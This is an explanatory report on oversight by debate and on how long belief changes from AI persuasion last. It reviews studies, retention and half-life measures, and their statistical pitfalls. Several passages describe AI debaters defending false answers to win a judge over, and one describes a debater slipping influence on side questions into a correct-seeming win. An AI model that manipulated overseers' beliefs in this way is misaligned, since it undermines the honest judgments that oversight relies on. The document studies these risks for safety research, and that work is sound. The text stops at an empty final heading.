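# How long belief changes caused by AI arguments last, and what this means for oversight by debate

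## What is oversight by debate, and why ask how long a judge's belief lasts?

Oversight by debate, usually just called "debate", is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a rival method, still calls debate the leading protocol of its kind.

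Debate with a human judge works by changing what the judge believes. Persuasion researchers have measured how far a conversation with an AI system shifts people's views, and some have checked weeks or months later how much of the shift remained. Their findings are relevant to debate only if it matters what a judge believes after the debate is over, and it is not obvious that it does.

### Supervising work that nobody can check

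Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. RLHF works only as well as the raters can judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check directly are called scalable oversight.

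Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. For a third group of tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to spot unaided. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might a criticism of that criticism. In debate, this exchange continues until the person has enough information to decide.

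In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that when nobody can check an answer, the right one is what a person would say if they had all the relevant knowledge, had their biases pointed out to them, and could think for as long as they liked. Real judges fall well short of that. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system takes more computation than anyone can do in their head. A debate is meant to be a substitute for the long reflection that takes less effort.

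### The protocol

In its simplest form a debate has five steps.

1. Both AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, for their own answer or against the other's, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.
5. The debater the judge picked wins and the other loses. Training rewards the win, so both systems learn to argue in ways that win over the judge.

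In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one true answer and one false one, so they can tell when the judge is wrong. Other rules vary between experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, and had both write at the same time so that neither could answer the other within a round. Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions, state a probability for each answer after every round, and decide when to stop.

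Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict human verdicts will judge most debates. After training, the debate is optional, since a user can take the answer from step 2 without it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate only as a way to label answers for training.

A debate can settle a hard question in a few short statements by narrowing it to a claim the judge can check. Suppose Alice, one debater, claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, and Bob, the other debater, says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the part he thinks is wrong, and after enough halvings they disagree about a single number. The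 judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. The full case for the right total is a huge tree of claims, and the debate follows only the branch where Bob thought Alice was weakest.

A formal version of debate replaces the judge with any algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one AI system supplies a supporting argument x for H to check, H can answer questions in the class NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x that H accepts". With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an argument x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. If the two sides alternate for a polynomial number of moves, H can answer every question in PSPACE, a class believed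 to be far larger than NP, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since human judges, unlike H, make mistakes.

### A debate about a story the judge has not read

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read science-fiction stories that the judge could not. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In the two sessions below, the debaters were people standing in for AI systems more capable than those that existed in 2023.

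The story was "The Cool War", and the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued, correctly, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The other argued that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% chance of being right.

The debater with the false answer had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The truthful debater quoted a later scene in which police have arrested two Cuban agents with a cache of arms, and the agents say a fat little Russian framed them. The judge missed the mention of arms and lowered the probability of the true answer to 30%. When the truthful debater complained, the judge conceded the mistake and raised it to 60%. The truthful debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice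 he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge noticed that all of this happened after the conversation the other side kept quoting, and that the other side had not contested it, and raised the probability to 99%.

Michael and colleagues ran the same question as a consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Here the consultant was assigned the false answer. The judge asked sensible questions, including what someone on the other side would quote. The consultant mentioned the arrests, called them a tough sell, and never produced the passage about the invoice in the car. The judge stayed at about 50% for most of a long exchange, then settled on 40% for the true answer, remarking that evidence might be hidden, and got the question wrong. The researchers picked this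 pair to illustrate a contrast, so it shows how an opponent can help, but not how often. Across all their human sessions, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like consultancy. A typical AI persuasion study has roughly the same structure, since each participant talks to one system instructed to argue one side. Most of what researchers know about how long AI-induced belief change lasts therefore comes from conversations that resemble consultancy more than debate.

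### The premise, and the moment it is about

Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar needs a story that holds up against every reply, while the opponent needs only one reply that the judge accepts. They hope that, if this claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

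They say this is an empirical question, and in 2018 they could test it only on a toy problem. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. When shown six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't. This difference is one reason debaters commit to their answers in step 2.

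In this game, a lie counts as refuted if the judge sides against it when the debate ends. Michael and colleagues gave each debater a score of log₂(p), where p is the probability the judge put on that debater's answer at the final turn. In the debate over "The Cool War", the truthful debater ended with p = 0.99 and a score of about −0.01, and the other ended with p = 0.01 and a score of about −6.6. Neither score would have changed if the judge had gone back to 50% by the next morning.

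Irving and colleagues worry about the judge's beliefs shifting, but only within a single debate. They write that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, and they suggest checking this by asking for the judge's opinion between statements. They treat each debate as an independent game. The premise could therefore be entirely right without showing what the judge will believe a week later. A judge might reject a lie on Monday because of a good rebuttal, but by Friday remember the lie better than the rebuttal.

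A related idea, easier to measure, is the truth advantage: the extent to which arguments for a true conclusion move people more than arguments for a false one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured something close to it, using AI judges and the Elo ratings familiar from chess. Each model got one rating for debates where it had the correct answer, E_C, and another for debates where it had the incorrect one, E_I. When a model debates a copy of itself, the predicted chance that the correct side wins is

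1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)),

so a gap of 100 points in favour of the truth would mean winning about 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that models did rate higher when arguing for the correct answer, and that the gap widened as the models became more persuasive overall.

In consultancy they found the reverse. Selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and judges became less accurate. So any advantage the truth has depends on the setting too. A false case might well persuade people more than a true one when they hear each alone, yet lose once an opponent can reply. The premise of debate requires only the latter. There are hints that wrong answers can also have the advantage in discussions among judges. When Carro and colleagues had like-minded judges deliberate in panels, minorities that started out right gave way more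 often than minorities that started out wrong.

### Belief in a fact and attitude to a policy

A judge can be wrong about why Pashkov sold the arms, because that question has a correct answer. Whether a country should adopt a universal basic income is a different sort of question, because people hold attitudes for or against it, and someone who moves ten points towards "for" has neither corrected an error nor made one.

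Much of the persuasion research measures attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with statements of political opinion before and after talking to a model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used a three-question index of views on universal basic income. Other studies examine checkable beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) followed up people whose misconceptions an AI system had tried to correct. In a study of debate, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people recruited for their existing views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it.

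Attitudes are hard to separate from factual beliefs because they rest partly on what people take the facts to be. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone building a model of human values can separate the two neatly. They want debate to handle ethical questions eventually, but for now it needs factual ones, because a judge can only be scored against a true answer. The judge must also be able to check at least a few facts. Otherwise nothing stops a debater from lying, as in Irving and Askell's example of a debate over a coin toss that only the debaters have seen. UK AISI's plan for using debate in practice limits it to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and leaves out value judgments.

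This limits what we can learn about debate from the persuasion studies. An attitude study can show how quickly an effect fades, but not whether true conclusions outlast false ones, because the attitudes it measures are not true or false. Researchers could still sort the arguments people heard by how accurate they were.

### What survives, and whether truth makes a difference

The usual measure of how much of a belief change lasts is retention, the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people. For attitudes, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and about a seventh remained after five to ten months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

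Differential decay occurs when judges retain a different share of a belief change depending on whether the conclusion is true or false. It can undo a truth advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the case for a true answer moves judges by 20 points and the case for a false one moves them by 15. If 30% of the first effect and 60% of the second remain a month later, the true case has 6 points left and the false one has 9. A study that measured beliefs only on the day of the debate would find the true case ahead and miss the reversal.

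How long a judge's belief lasts may not matter to debate. The judge's verdict goes into training when the judge gives it, and later changes in the judge's belief don't alter the record. In UK AISI's plan, a model that simulates human judges picks the winners, and training continues while the system is in use, with new debates about its new answers and actions. No step in that process uses what a person remembers of an old debate.

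On the other hand, a human judge who hears many debates may carry something from one into the next. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe even when the verdict is correct. A debater usually has several ways to win, and can choose the one that also nudges the judge on some other matter, which may influence later judgments. In their mathematical model, the information about a hidden side question that a debater slips into the transcript can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round adds little. But the model measures information in the transcript, not how much of it a person would retain by the next debate.

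## How is the durability of a belief change measured?

Most follow-up studies of AI persuasion use the same design. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk with an AI system that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group does the same but talks with the AI about something unrelated. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask everyone to rate the statement once more. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was an early study of this kind.

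*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is a large recent example of measuring durability by asking people the same questions again months later. Participants answered three questions about a UK policy, then talked with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 participants answered the three questions again.

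At each date t, the effect E(t) is the average rating in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group, with the sign set so that a positive effect is a shift toward the persuader's position. Researchers usually adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

### Retention and half-life

In this notation, retention is

r(t) = E(t) / E(0),

where E(0) is the immediate effect. Both must come from the same people: if those who came back were also the easiest to persuade, dividing their later effect by everyone's immediate effect would make the change look more durable than it was. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* therefore includes only participants who gave ratings on both occasions. Retention can come out above 1: *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) gives a figure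 of 1.02 after two weeks, which is indistinguishable from no fading at all.

If an effect loses the same proportion of its size every day, it has a half-life h, and

r(t) = 2^(−t/h), so h = t / log₂(1/r(t)).

In an example with invented numbers, some judges hear arguments for a true conclusion and others hear arguments for a false one. Both sets of arguments shift beliefs by 12 points on a 0–100 scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A month later, retention is 40% (4.8 points) for the true conclusion and 25% (3.0 points) for the false one, which gives half-lives of about 23 and 15 days. There is no truth advantage immediately after the arguments, so the whole difference at one month comes from differential decay.

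A half-life is a convenient way to describe the result of one follow-up but a poor way to predict the next, because real effects may not have a constant half-life. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data from *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, in which 375 people with a strong misconception about psychology talked with an AI that corrected it, read an accurate textbook-style passage, or had a neutral chat with an AI. Belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower after the corrective dialogue than after the neutral chat, and the gap shrank to 29.6 points after ten days and 20.8 after two months. The ten-day figure implies a half-life of about 33 days, but the two-month figure implies about 74. Both estimates are rough, but a slowing rate of loss would fit what memory researchers find. *To-be-forgotten information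 shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information* fits forgetting with a power function of time, in which the proportion lost each day gets smaller.

### When the control group moves

Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they believe several misconceptions, then try to correct the one each person rated highest. Some of those ratings will be high partly by chance, because someone misread the question or clicked further along the scale than usual. When people rate the same misconception again, their ratings will be lower on average even if nobody has tried to change their minds. This is regression to the mean, and without a control group researchers can't tell it apart from lasting persuasion.

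*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* chose its misconceptions in this way. Between the end of the session and the two-month follow-up, belief fell by 9.8 points in the neutral group, which had heard no correction, and rose by 6.0 points in the group that the AI had corrected. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed by 15.8 points, and about 62% of that came from the neutral group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn against treating the 15.8 points as a rebound in the corrected group's belief.

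Whether that warning is right depends on why the control group's ratings fell, which can't be determined from the ratings. The researchers think regression to the mean may explain part of the fall. If it was the cause, the same downward drift probably affected the corrected group, and that group's 6-point rise understates how much of the correction wore off. But if people in the control group got curious and looked the misconception up, they were learning what the corrected group already knew, and only 6 points of the correction wore off.

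Measured retention also depends on the comparison group, even when the people and dialogues being assessed are the same. Compared with the neutral chat, the corrective dialogue kept 57% of its effect after two months. Its advantage over the textbook passage fell from 9.8 points to 8.2, so 84% of that advantage remained.

A control group is less useful if its starting ratings differ from those of the persuaded group. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Their chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings also drift toward the middle without persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. The control ratings averaged about 5.5, close to the midpoint, so any drift in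 them would mostly cancel out. The shifts were slightly larger after two weeks than on the day, but not significantly. The persuasion may have taken time to have its full effect, or drift may have appeared only once people had forgotten their first answers. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

### Dropouts, politeness and later learning

A retention figure based only on people who returned doesn't show what happened to everyone else. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 16% of participants did not return after a month or more. Among those who did, 34% of the change in candidate preference remained. That figure fell to 25% when the researchers assumed that everyone who stayed away had fully reverted to their original view. The assumption is harsh, but a drop of that size matters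 when comparing two retention figures. In the invented example, the gap between 40% and 25% would vanish if three-eighths of the people who heard the true case had dropped out and fully reverted, and nobody who heard the false case had done so.

Unequal dropout is a bigger worry, because it can leave randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. In the misconceptions study, 88% of the corrected group returned at two months but only 80% of the neutral group did. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested how the results would change if the missing neutral participants held their misconceptions up to 30 points more strongly than predicted. In the worst case, the gap still narrowed, but the neutral group's share of the narrowing fell from 62% to 39%.

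After fifteen minutes with a persuasive chatbot, participants can guess what the study is about, and they may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. If this politeness is strongest right after the conversation, it inflates the immediate effect and makes retention look too low. Suppose that 3 of the 12 points in the example were politeness and had disappeared a month later. The 4.8 points left would then be 53% of the real 9-point shift, rather than 40% of the measured 12-point shift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that politeness and inattentive answering can hardly explain effects that persist for months. This is a good reason to think that some of the original change was real, but it doesn't show that all of it was.

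Between the two dates, people read the news, search the web and talk to one another. Anything that reaches both groups equally cancels out when researchers subtract the control group's result. But the conversation may prompt people to look the topic up, and what they find becomes part of the measured effect. They will mostly find support for true conclusions and evidence against false ones. That alone could produce 40% retention for true conclusions and 25% for false ones, even if people remembered both sets of arguments equally well.

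The researchers may also add information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants received a debrief after their second rating. If a study of true and false conclusions then told people which arguments were false, as ethics boards might well require, the follow-up would partly measure the effect of the debrief.

### A ratio with a small numerator

By the follow-up, the effect and usually the sample have shrunk, so the numerator of r(t) is often not much larger than its margin of error. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is 5% retention. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.4 runs from −1.1 to 1.9, and dividing by 7.3 gives retention between −15% and 26%. The same calculation for the AI persuaders, whose retention was 14%, gives a range of about 3% to 26%. Both ranges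 would be somewhat wider if they allowed for error in the immediate effects. These data therefore can't establish that the AI's effect was more durable, even though its estimated retention was nearly three times as high.

The invented example has the same problem. With 500 people in each persuaded group, 500 controls and a standard deviation of 20 points, each effect has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Retention could be from 19% to 61% for the true conclusion, and from 4% to 46% for the false one. Adjusting for first ratings would narrow these ranges, but distinguishing 40% retention from 25% would still require a much larger sample.

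Lin and colleagues regress each person's change from the first rating to the follow-up on that person's change during the session, controlling for the first rating. A slope of 1 means that people kept all of the change, and a slope of 0 means that how far someone moved during the session doesn't predict where they ended up. In simulations covering 400 combinations of settings, all with some persistence built in, the slope was statistically significant in 85% of cases, while a plain comparison of the groups at follow-up, using the same data, was significant in only 41%. In their real data, the slope for candidate preference was 0.34 and clearly above zero, while the plain comparison implied that 26% of the effect remained but could not rule out zero.

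The extra power comes with drawbacks. The slope reflects every reason some people moved further than others, including reasons unrelated to which candidate the AI supported. In the simulations, persistence does not depend on how far a person moved, which may not be true of real people. The method also leaves out sleeper effects, in which someone whose view did not change during the conversation changes it later. Lin and colleagues exclude these on purpose because they want to know what happens to the initial change, but a plain comparison of the groups would include them.

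### Points left and share kept

In the example, both conclusions start with a 12-point shift. Suppose instead that the true case moves people by 12 points and the false case by 8, and that both have 40% retention, so there is no differential decay. A month later, 4.8 and 3.2 points are left. People who heard the true case have lost 7.2 points and the others have lost 4.8, so belief in the true conclusion seems to have faded more. The gap between the two has also shrunk, from 4 points to 1.6. A standard test of whether two groups change differently over time compares changes in points, so with enough participants it would find a difference.

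*Measuring forgetting* describes how memory researchers have had this argument about word lists. Slamecka and McElree had people study lists once or three times, then tested them immediately, after one day and after five days. Extra study raised the starting level but hardly affected the rate of forgetting, and they concluded that forgetting can be compared fairly between groups that start at different levels. Loftus disagreed, using radioactive material as a model. A large lump and a small lump of the same substance have the same half-life, but the large one loses more grams every day.

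Measuring loss in points rather than proportions can change a study's conclusion. In *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information*, the experimenters told people which items to remember and which to forget. The two kinds of item faded differently in only one of the two experiments when the experimenters compared absolute losses, but people forgot the to-be-forgotten items faster when they compared proportional losses. The experimenters considered the proportional result theoretically sounder.

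Retention is the better measure for testing whether truth makes beliefs last, but it allows a fair comparison between a large shift and a small one only if the size of a shift doesn't itself affect how quickly it fades. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* (Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues, 2022) argues that how much people learn at first doesn't affect how quickly they forget it, but it also cites work suggesting that more exposure slows forgetting over short intervals. These are studies of memory, and beliefs might behave differently. The cleanest experiment would use true and false arguments that initially shift people's beliefs by the same amount.

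### Why a rating fell

Suppose a judge leaves the debate about Pashkov 99% sure of the right answer, and a month later says 60%. The judge may have forgotten about the invoice in the stolen car, remembered it but slipped back towards the even odds they started with, or since read an essay that makes a decent case for the other answer. The rating is 60% in each case, so it doesn't show which of these happened. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues likewise caution that their results describe average ratings and do not identify what changed in any one person.

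Average retention also doesn't show how much retention varies between people. An average of 40% could mean that everyone kept 40% of their shift, or that four in ten people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

How to respond to the fall depends on its cause. Rereading the transcript would probably help the judge who forgot the invoice. It might do nothing for the judge who read the essay, and perhaps it shouldn't if the essay was good. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people at follow-up which arguments they remember and what they have come across since.

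## How long do belief changes caused by AI arguments last?

One or two months after the conversation, studies have found that between about a third and all of the immediate effect remained. In the only study with a ten-month follow-up, about a seventh remained. Changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories have lasted best and changes in political views worst, though the difference looks smaller when less famous studies are included.

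### Conspiracy theories and misconceptions

Costello and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and people rated how likely that sentence was to be true. The researchers kept the 774 people who gave a rating of at least 50 out of 100. Each had three rounds of conversation with the model, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. For 60% of people, the model argued against their theory and could respond to the reasons they had given. It discussed a neutral topic with the rest, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

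The arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chats did, a cut of about a fifth. When 529 people rated their theory again two months later, their belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 2.3). If the control group's ratings were just as steady, between 86% and 114% of the reduction remained.

About 32% of the participants were missing at two months. They had started with much the same level of belief as the people who stayed, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the two groups ended with similar beliefs. When the researchers assumed that non-returners had gone fully back to their first rating, they still found an effect of 12.7 points. However, that check covered only 14% of participants, so it seems not to account for everyone who was missing.

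Belief also fell in theories that the conversation hadn't discussed. Participants rated 15 well-known theories, and their belief in the ones they had already believed fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversations and by 3.3 after the neutral ones. The 3.3-point fall is probably regression to the mean, since nobody had argued with the participants in the neutral conversations. The difference between the two groups was about 6 points, and two months later it was still 5.3.

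*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, used nearly the same design but got a less clear result. The study recruited 1,224 US adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with one group about their belief and chatted with another about working from home. A third group only read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no evidence against it.

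That third group helps estimate how much of the effect is politeness. People who lower their ratings just to look respectable should also do so after reading the bare statement. But the arguments lowered belief by 9.3 points relative to the statement, compared with 13.1 relative to the neutral chat, so politeness probably explains less than a third of the immediate effect.

Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people came back. The researchers used the regression method of Lin and colleagues, in which the slope measures how much of each person's change during the session remains at follow-up. The slope was 0.49, so about half of the change remained. The people who had heard the arguments seem to have kept more of their change. Their average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it and was 70.3 at follow-up, so 80% of the drop remained.

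Rabb and colleagues attribute most of this discrepancy to the control group, whose ratings drifted down in the meantime. This drift flattens the slope because people whose ratings hadn't changed in the first session still ended up lower. Careless answers also flatten it. If someone clicks five points lower than they meant to at the end of the session, then answers accurately a month later, those five points count as persuasion that wore off. Lin and colleagues validated the method with simulations that leave out this kind of error, because random noise affects only the follow-up rating. So 49% could well be too low. It also isn't directly comparable with the result of Costello and colleagues, who modelled average ratings instead.

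*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* shows the same difference between the two ways of measuring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against myths such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the effect, relative to a neutral chat, remained after ten days and 55% after two months. But among people who completed every survey, average belief in the group Claude corrected fell from 91.2 to 52.3 and had risen only to 57.1 two months later, so 88% of the drop remained. For people who read a textbook-style passage instead, 86% remained.

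The figures based on people's own starting points are too high because of regression to the mean, and those based on control groups are too low if people in those groups looked things up. For both antisemitic theories and psychology myths, probably between half and four-fifths of the change lasted a month or two.

### Political attitudes and votes

Changes in political views fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, UK adults talked with a model for about nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved their agreement with a political statement by roughly 10 points. A month later, 36% of the effect of people's first chat remained, and 42% of the effect of their second.

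Lin and colleagues ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and their follow-up concerns the American one. About 2,300 people named the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI system that searched the web as needed and argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nobody had a neutral conversation, so the effect is the difference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at around 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves. They see the follow-up as evidence against dismissing such shifts as too volatile to matter.

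The usual summary, that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, comes from the slope of 0.34 for candidate preference, which has a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. The slopes for how people said they would vote were higher, at 0.50 for Harris and 0.63 for Trump. Comparing the two groups directly gives much less consistent results. The effect on voting for Harris seems hardly to have faded, going from 3.1 percentage points among all participants on the day to 3.0 among those who returned, while the effect on voting for Trump seems to have vanished, falling from 2.2 points to 0.04. Both follow-up figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and immediate effects this small leave very little to measure a month later.

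*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much larger initial effect and a much longer follow-up. It compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The dialogues covered ten UK policies, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them best. Just over two-thirds of the 4,055 participants returned for the follow-up, after a median of ten months in the first two experiments and five months in the third.

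The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect fell to almost zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, although they analysed it with the statistical model they had preregistered for the immediate effect. The remaining 1.9-point shift is nearly as large as the one the Harris and Trump conversations produced on the day they took place.

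In a separate experiment by the same team, an AI system or a canvasser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, everyone got a new £1 and the same choice, and the researchers could detect neither effect. The persuasion may not have worn off completely, though. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to a third of the lead could have survived. A second donation is also a different decision from the first, because someone who still thinks highly of the charity may feel they have already given.

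The next longest delay was 18 weeks. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, had GPT-3.5 argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, which most economists support and most Americans don't. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. The conversations took about four minutes and moved attitudes by nearly 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. Of the 632 people who started, 350 remained at 18 weeks. Those who had talked with the AI were still 0.32 points more favourable than when they began. This change was statistically significant, and Sheen concluded that it was durable.

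But the difference between the persuaded and control groups was not significant at seven or 18 weeks. At 18 weeks it was 0.36 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.5 points implied by the test statistic, so the result is equally consistent with complete fading and no fading. Sheen also reports that, of four styles of argument, only storytelling still had a significant effect after seven weeks. But its p-value was 0.045, compared with 0.08 for utilitarian arguments, and the overall test showed no significant difference in how attitudes changed between conditions, so there is little reason to think the effects of stories last longer.

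The table gives retention relative to the comparison group. Effects are in points out of 100 except where it states otherwise.

| Study | Subject | AI system | Delay and people returning | Immediate effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 days (631); 2 months (529) | 16.8 | No detectable fading |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35–44 days (896) | 13.1 | 49% (slope) |
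| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Psychology misconceptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 days (359); 2 months (326) | 36.6 | 80%; 55% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK political issues | GPT-4o | 1 month | About 10 | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | Several AI agents with web search | Over a month (about 1,900) | 2–3 | 34% (slope); 26% (plain comparison) |
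| Sheen | Legal kidney sales | GPT-3.5 | 7 weeks (449); 18 weeks (350) | Nearly 0.6 out of 9 | Too imprecise to tell |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Ten UK policies | Six models | 5–10 months (2,782) | 12.9 | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | Ten UK policies | None | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 5% |
| The same, donations | Gifts to charity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4.5 months | 21 pence out of £1 | Not detectable |

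### One half-life does not fit

If political attitudes faded at a constant rate, a single half-life would account for both the one-month and the ten-month results. Retention of 36% to 42% after 30 days implies a half-life of 20 to 24 days. Retention of 1.9/12.9 after ten months, or about 304 days, implies

h = 304 / log₂(12.9/1.9) ≈ 110 days.

The confidence interval for the 1.9 points stretches this to anywhere from about 61 to 155 days, which is still far from 24.

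Each half-life fits the other result badly. With a half-life of 24 days, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.002 points after ten months, but even the bottom of the measured range is 0.4 points. Some participants came back after only five months, but if all of them had, the predicted effect would still be just 0.16 points. A half-life of 110 days would leave 83% of the effect after one month, about twice what the researchers found.

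A curve that falls quickly and then levels off fits both results. One candidate is the power function that memory researchers use. With t in months,

r(t) = 0.39 × t^(−0.42)

gives 39% after one month and 15% after ten, though it can't describe the first few days, when it would exceed 100%. Another possibility is that people differ. Suppose 15% of the change is permanent and the rest has a half-life of 16 days. That also gives about 39% and 15%, and the average levels off simply because the quick-fading part has gone.

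Under the power function, the effect would keep shrinking, to about 10% of its initial size after two years, whereas under the mixture it would stay at 15%. But the two curves are hard to tell apart at the delays researchers have used. At two months, the power function gives 29% and the mixture 21%, a difference of one point for a 12-point effect.

All of this assumes that the two studies measured the same process at different times, which they may not have. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o alone, while the ten-month figure averages over six models, several of them newer. The conversations in the ten-month study were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and covered policies that expert debaters had chosen because they thought they could argue them well. Those arguments may have been more memorable. If 83% of their effect remained after a month, the effect could have had a constant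 half-life of 110 days, without levelling off. Nobody surveyed those participants at one month, so the data can't rule this out.

The best evidence that fading slows comes from *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, where the implied half-life grew longer between the two follow-ups. But the study covered psychology, not politics, and much of the fading it measured came from changes in the control group. It is reasonable to expect political effects to fade more slowly as time goes on, but not to predict what percentage will remain in a given month.

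### Why might beliefs about facts last longer?

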